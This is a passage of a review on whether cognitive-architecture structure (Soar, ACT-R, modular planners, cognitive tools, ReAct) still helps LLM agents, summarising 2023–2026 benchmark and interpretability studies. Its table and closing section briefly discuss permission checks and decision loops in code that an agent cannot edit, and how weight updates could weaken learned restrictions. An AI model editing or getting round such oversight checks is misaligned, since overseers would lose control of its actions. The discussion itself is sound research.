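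- Symbol abstraction heads represent each word by its role, A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads find the word that has that role.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same word had role A in one and role B in the other. Copying the heads' activity from one prompt to the other shifted the model's answer as the account predicted. As they disabled these heads, the probability of a correct answer quickly fell to zero, while disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect until nearly all of them were off. However, the representations of roles still carried some information about the particular words, so the variables are only approximately abstract, unlike those in a Soar rule. Yang and colleagues suggest that this remaining information might explain why models reason better about some subjects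 than others.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on similar patterns to find out where these mechanisms come from. They swapped the network's internal representations of the two roles and counted how often its answer changed to match. The answer almost never did after training on 200 different examples, but did every time after training on 100,000. The same effect appeared in simpler networks without attention, so varied training data mattered more than the transformer's design.

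Correct answers may not show that a model has learned the intended rule. In one of Li and Webb's experiments, each word always had the same role in the training data. The network answered nearly all ordinary test questions correctly, but swapping the roles had almost no effect. It had apparently learned which words go where instead of the rule. In small-vocabulary networks trained this way, accuracy collapsed when Li and Webb reversed the words' roles.

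These studies show that networks can learn variables that a designer would once have had to build in, which covers part of what rule matching does. They don't identify anything like an impasse, a record that chunking could use, or a fixed decision procedure. A scaffold that exchanges only text with a model also can't read the model's internal variables.

### Nearest substitutes

A scaffold can still serve the same purpose by other means. Wray and colleagues point out that cognitive architectures already achieve the same purpose in different ways. Soar reconsiders an earlier choice by withdrawing a proposal when the facts supporting it change, while another family of agent designs does so by weighing whether to keep a plan. The substitutes below serve similar purposes to the original mechanisms, but most provide only part of what those mechanisms rely on.

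| Mechanism | What it presupposes | Nearest substitute in a scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Rule matching | Conditions that definitely hold or fail | Code that checks structured data, such as a file's existence or a test result |
| Subgoals from impasses | A decision procedure that detects when knowledge is insufficient | Failed tests, disagreement between samples or a separate verifier |
| Withdrawal of proposals | A link between each proposal and the facts supporting it | Stored conditions for each plan, which code rechecks at every step |
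| Chunking | A record of what produced each result | A log of tool calls, plus trials of the new skill on changed inputs |
| Production compilation | Two identifiable rules with a predictable combined effect | A script that joins tool calls which regularly follow one another |
| Fixed decision cycle | Control that stored knowledge can't alter | A loop and permission checks in code that the agent can't edit |
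| Activation | Automatic records of when the agent used each item | Timestamps and retrieval counts, ideally limited to confirmed successes |
| Utility | Rewards credited to the rules that fired | Success rates for each skill, based on checks outside the model |

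## Does structure borrowed from cognitive architectures still help stronger models?

Structure borrowed from cognitive architectures sometimes still helps stronger models, depending on what the structure does. Training has already replaced much of the structure that guides a model's reasoning. Structure that stores information or enforces limits does what a model with fixed weights can't do for itself. The size of the benefit is hard to measure, because many comparisons give the structured agent more computation or set it against a weak baseline.

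### Agent templates and the bitter lesson

Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue for borrowing such structure in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*. They define an agent template as a graph in which each vertex is a tool or a language model with a particular role, and each edge passes one component's output to another. In Tree of Thoughts, for example, the vertices are a generator and an evaluator. A component runs when all its inputs are ready. The graph has no cycles, so it describes a single pass, and the agent must output anything it needs to remember and take it as input on the next pass.

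Agents have too many possible designs to try them all, and builders in fields such as healthcare often lack the data to compare even a few. Liu and colleagues argue that cognitive science and older AI research offer designs that people have already tested on similar problems. An agent is also easier to understand if each part has a known job.

Their most persuasive example concerns exploration. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel in an unfamiliar building. Under an older method called posterior sampling, it picks a plausible office, goes there, and tries another if that one is wrong. Under information-directed sampling, it might first visit the building directory, which is never the destination but shows where to go. Dilip Arumugam and Thomas Griffiths built language-model versions of both methods in 2025. In a number-guessing game, the information-directed agent tested the unknown digits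 before combining the correct ones, and came closer to the best possible strategy than the other agent, as expected from the theory behind the original methods. The test was preliminary and covered one game, but it shows that a template can help researchers predict which agent will do better.

The opposing view comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which improved results at first, but that general methods using more computation eventually outperformed them. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. If the same is true of agents, a hand-built planner may help today's model but become unnecessary, or a hindrance, once the next model learns to plan during training.

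Sutton recommended two general methods, search and learning, and Soar has mechanisms for both. His argument therefore applies more to hand-written rules and problem spaces than to impasses or chunking. A scaffold that always divides reasoning among a planner, a critic and a judge is closer to what he warned against.

Liu and colleagues concede that many methods for dividing up tasks appeared before reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of thought, and that these models can often break up a task unaided. They regard the use of explicit templates with such models, especially on longer tasks, as an open research problem.

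### The Modular Agentic Planner

One of the templates they discuss is the Modular Agentic Planner, which Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, based partly on research into the brain's prefrontal cortex. According to *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the version published in *Nature Communications*, language models can often perform each part of planning separately but struggle to coordinate the parts. The planner therefore makes separate calls to the model for six jobs:

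- The task decomposer sets a subgoal.
- The actor proposes moves.
- The monitor rejects moves that break the rules and tells the actor why.
- The predictor works out what each move would lead to.
- The evaluator estimates how many more moves the agent would need.
- The orchestrator decides whether the agent has reached its goal.

The full version looks two moves ahead and chooses the move that leads to the best position. Like Soar, it separates proposing, rejecting and comparing. But it searches even when the choice is obvious, as Tree of Thoughts does.

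Mondal and colleagues tested it with GPT-4 on the three-disc Tower of Hanoi. They rewrote the puzzle as numbers in three lists so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on solutions from its training data. The table shows the average cost per problem.

| Method | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with worked examples | 1 | 811 | 190 | 46% |
| The same with chain-of-thought | 1 | 1,310 | 422 | 42% |
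| Tree of Thoughts | 46 | 26,650 | 7,524 | 6% |
| Modular Agentic Planner | 149 | 109,090 | 14,544 | 74% |
| The planner, reusing repeated results | 42 | 47,242 | 2,766 | 77% |

Even the version of the planner that used fewer tokens needed 58 times as many input tokens as one prompt with worked examples. Extra calls alone don't explain the planner's success, since Tree of Thoughts made slightly more calls and did far worse. A tougher baseline would have GPT-4 write dozens of complete solutions and have a short program select one that obeys the rules and reaches the goal. Three discs on three pegs allow only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements, so a conventional search program could solve every problem almost instantly.

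The planner solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 without examples, which solved 11%. But the planner's decomposer had also received a strategy for the puzzle. When Mondal and colleagues gave GPT-4 that strategy with chain-of-thought examples, it solved 50%, which reduced the planner's lead to 24 percentage points.

Removing the decomposer lowered the planner's success rate from 74% to 50%, removing the search lowered it to 32%, and removing the monitor lowered it to 27%. Without the monitor, 31% of moves broke the rules.

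On PlanBench, a broader set of planning problems, a version of the planner without lookahead solved 24% of delivery problems, compared with 17% for chain-of-thought. On Mystery Blocksworld, a blocks puzzle with misleading names for objects and actions, it solved 27.4%, compared with 10.6%. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues reported that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 52.8% of Mystery Blocksworld problems from a single prompt without examples. It also used a lot of computation for hidden reasoning, but it didn't need separately designed modules. On this kind of puzzle, training appears to have replaced much of what the planner supplied.

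### Cognitive tools

A trained reasoning model is also a useful comparison for a method that cites ACT-R. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti, 2025) gives models four tools, which analyse the question, recall similar problems, check the answer and backtrack. Each tool is a separate call to the same model with its own instructions. Unlike the planner, the model decides which tools to use and when.

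On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the tools raised GPT-4.1's score from 26.7% to 43.3%, close to o1-preview's 44.6%. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain is about five more correct answers. Larger open models gained more than smaller ones. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 2.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B by 14.9, while Llama 3.1 8B improved by 3.0 and Llama 3.3 70B by 16.7. This is evidence against the idea that structure mainly compensates for a weak model, at least for models not specially trained to reason.

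The baseline was weak, however. It received only the problem and an instruction to solve it, whereas the model with tools had much longer instructions and could make extra calls and write code. Ebouky and colleagues also tested a single prompt that listed eight reasoning steps. On 50 mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.8% with the basic prompt, 66.0% with the list and 80.0% with the tools. The tools therefore did more than remind the model to reason step by step, but the comparison didn't control for computation or separate the benefit of writing code from that of the tools.

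### Do ReAct's thoughts matter?

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) changes one part of ReAct at a time, which makes it clearer why the method works. The paper is a later version of the study that disputed the explanation for ReAct's success. The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks completed using prompts with two worked examples each.

| Model | Actions only | ReAct | All thoughts at the start | Empty advice added | Examples of another task |
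|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

The "empty advice" told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, without information about the task. For the two GPT models that ReAct made worse, empty advice worked slightly better than useful thoughts. But Claude Opus did best with ReAct and worst with empty advice, apart from the test with examples of another task, so the content of the thoughts probably helped it. Bhambri and colleagues used only 60 tasks for GPT-4 and Claude Opus, so small differences in those models' results mean little.

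The examples had a much more consistent effect. When both examples came from another type of task, every model's success rate fell below 7%, even though the two types shared most of their actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples involved putting away one object and the task involved two.

These numbers reflect particular prompts as well as models. In Bhambri and colleagues' tests of ReAct, GPT-4o completed no ALFWorld tasks under the baselines or any variation. In Guo and colleagues' tests of SKILL-DISCO, a ReAct agent using the same model completed 82.0% of ALFWorld tasks.

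### Minimal and elaborate scaffolds

More recent evidence comes from coding benchmarks, where researchers have run the same models in several scaffolds. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed results from SWE-bench Verified, including an overlapping group of ten models and ten scaffolds. In that group, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%. These estimates are rough, and the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

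A share of 14% can still matter. On the study's scale, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise a 50% chance of fixing a bug to about 72%, while a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 91%. Changing the scaffold changed which of two models did better in only two of 15 comparisons, both of them close.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Inkling in three scaffolds, including mini-swe-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7%, and the task 32%. These shares are smaller than those in *Model or Scaffold?* partly because they describe single runs, whose outcomes depend heavily on the task and on chance. In both studies, the model mattered several times as much as the scaffold. Inkling was the only model whose scores clearly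 differed between scaffolds, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi scaffold than in the other two.

The scaffold affected token use more than success rate. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds. The typical failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the typical successful one. Failed agents had usually kept working instead of giving up, so detecting a lack of progress could save many tokens even if it didn't help them solve more tasks.

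*Harness Engineering* (2026) suggests that success rises steeply as a scaffold gains a few basic tools, then levels off, and that further work mainly improves safety and ease of use. It presents this as an intuition, supported by mini-swe-agent's score of about 74% on SWE-bench Verified. The pattern fits the coding results, but those benchmarks measure isolated tasks, where a scaffold's memory of earlier work can't help.

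Step limits can also distort a comparison. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B on writing missing code. The model scored 66.6 when it was given the relevant file. In a scaffold where it had to find the file's contents itself, it scored 39.6 with a limit of ten steps and 63.5 with a limit of 75. The smaller 7B version scored 5.9 without the scaffold and 24.5 with it, even with only ten steps. Most of the larger model's loss at ten steps came from the limit, so the ten-step results alone are poor evidence that structure helps weak models but harms strong ones.

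### Does the benefit shrink as models improve?

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) directly tested whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models and found no general decline. GAIA is a set of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a combination of planner, actor and rater. He registered his predictions beforehand, including one that the strongest models would depend less on the scaffold.

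On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 20 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5. Some gap would appear by chance even if all three scaffolds were equally good, so GPT-5.5's result is weak evidence of any effect. A software defect also disrupted many of the Claude runs, mostly in the two structured scaffolds. When Starace left those runs out, the gap rose to 22 points for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Leaving them out would overstate the benefit of structure if the defect mainly affected hard questions.

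The study gives limited evidence about training because Starace turned off reasoning mode in every model. This kept the conditions equal but removed the ability most likely to make an external planner unnecessary. The ReAct agent also had different tools from the other two, so its lower scores may partly reflect its tools. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, and the one with a planner and executor did clearly better with Haiku on the easier questions.

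The benefit may have shrunk on coding tasks. Starace cites an earlier result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a basic set-up and 62.2% with a better one. That gap is much larger than the differences between scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. But the tasks differ, and even a minimal scaffold in 2026 may include features that the earlier basic set-up lacked. A proper test would run old and new models in the same scaffolds, with reasoning turned on and equal token budgets.

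### Psychological labels

Even a performance gain in a well-controlled experiment doesn't show that ideas from psychology caused it. Wray and colleagues point out that "Generative Agents" doesn't describe its system's memory as episodic, although other researchers often cite it as an example of episodic memory. The system's success therefore isn't evidence that copying human memory helped.

Some of Liu and colleagues' examples have the same weakness. They interpret reasoning models as a form of the "think aloud" method, in which psychologists ask people to describe their thoughts, and chain-of-thought prompting as a kind of search. These comparisons are useful but don't show that either theory guided the design. Arumugam and Griffiths' agents are better evidence because the older algorithms specified how the agents should work.

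Mondal and colleagues drew on neuroscience from the start, comparing their monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in detecting conflict. But they also say they needed a monitor because language models tend to break a task's rules. Their ablation shows that checking moves helps GPT-4, which would be true even if the brain worked differently. Similarly, cognitive tools borrow ACT-R's general idea of separate mental operations, but not its buffers, activation or learned utilities.

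### What training can and cannot replace

Planning, breaking up a task and checking an answer are the parts of a scaffold that training can most easily replace, as long as the work fits in one context, because they consist of text that a model can learn to produce itself. Training can also teach a model when to use a scaffold's functions, as it did for context folding, but the scaffold still has to carry them out.

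A model with fixed weights can't remember last week's session on its own, however well it reasons. This may be why 2026 studies still found benefits from skills based on confirmed successes and from separate banks of facts and advice. Code in the scaffold can also enforce limits that training can't guarantee a model will respect.

Models that update their weights during use could change part of this division. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training material from a passage and then trains on it. SEAL raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about the passages from 32.7% to 47.0%, without the passages in its context. Training could therefore eventually provide memory across sessions, but the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned from new ones.

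Updates to a model's weights are still hard to inspect or undo. They also make limits enforced in code more important, because a new update could weaken a restriction the model learned earlier. A permission check in code would still work after the update, provided the agent couldn't change that code.
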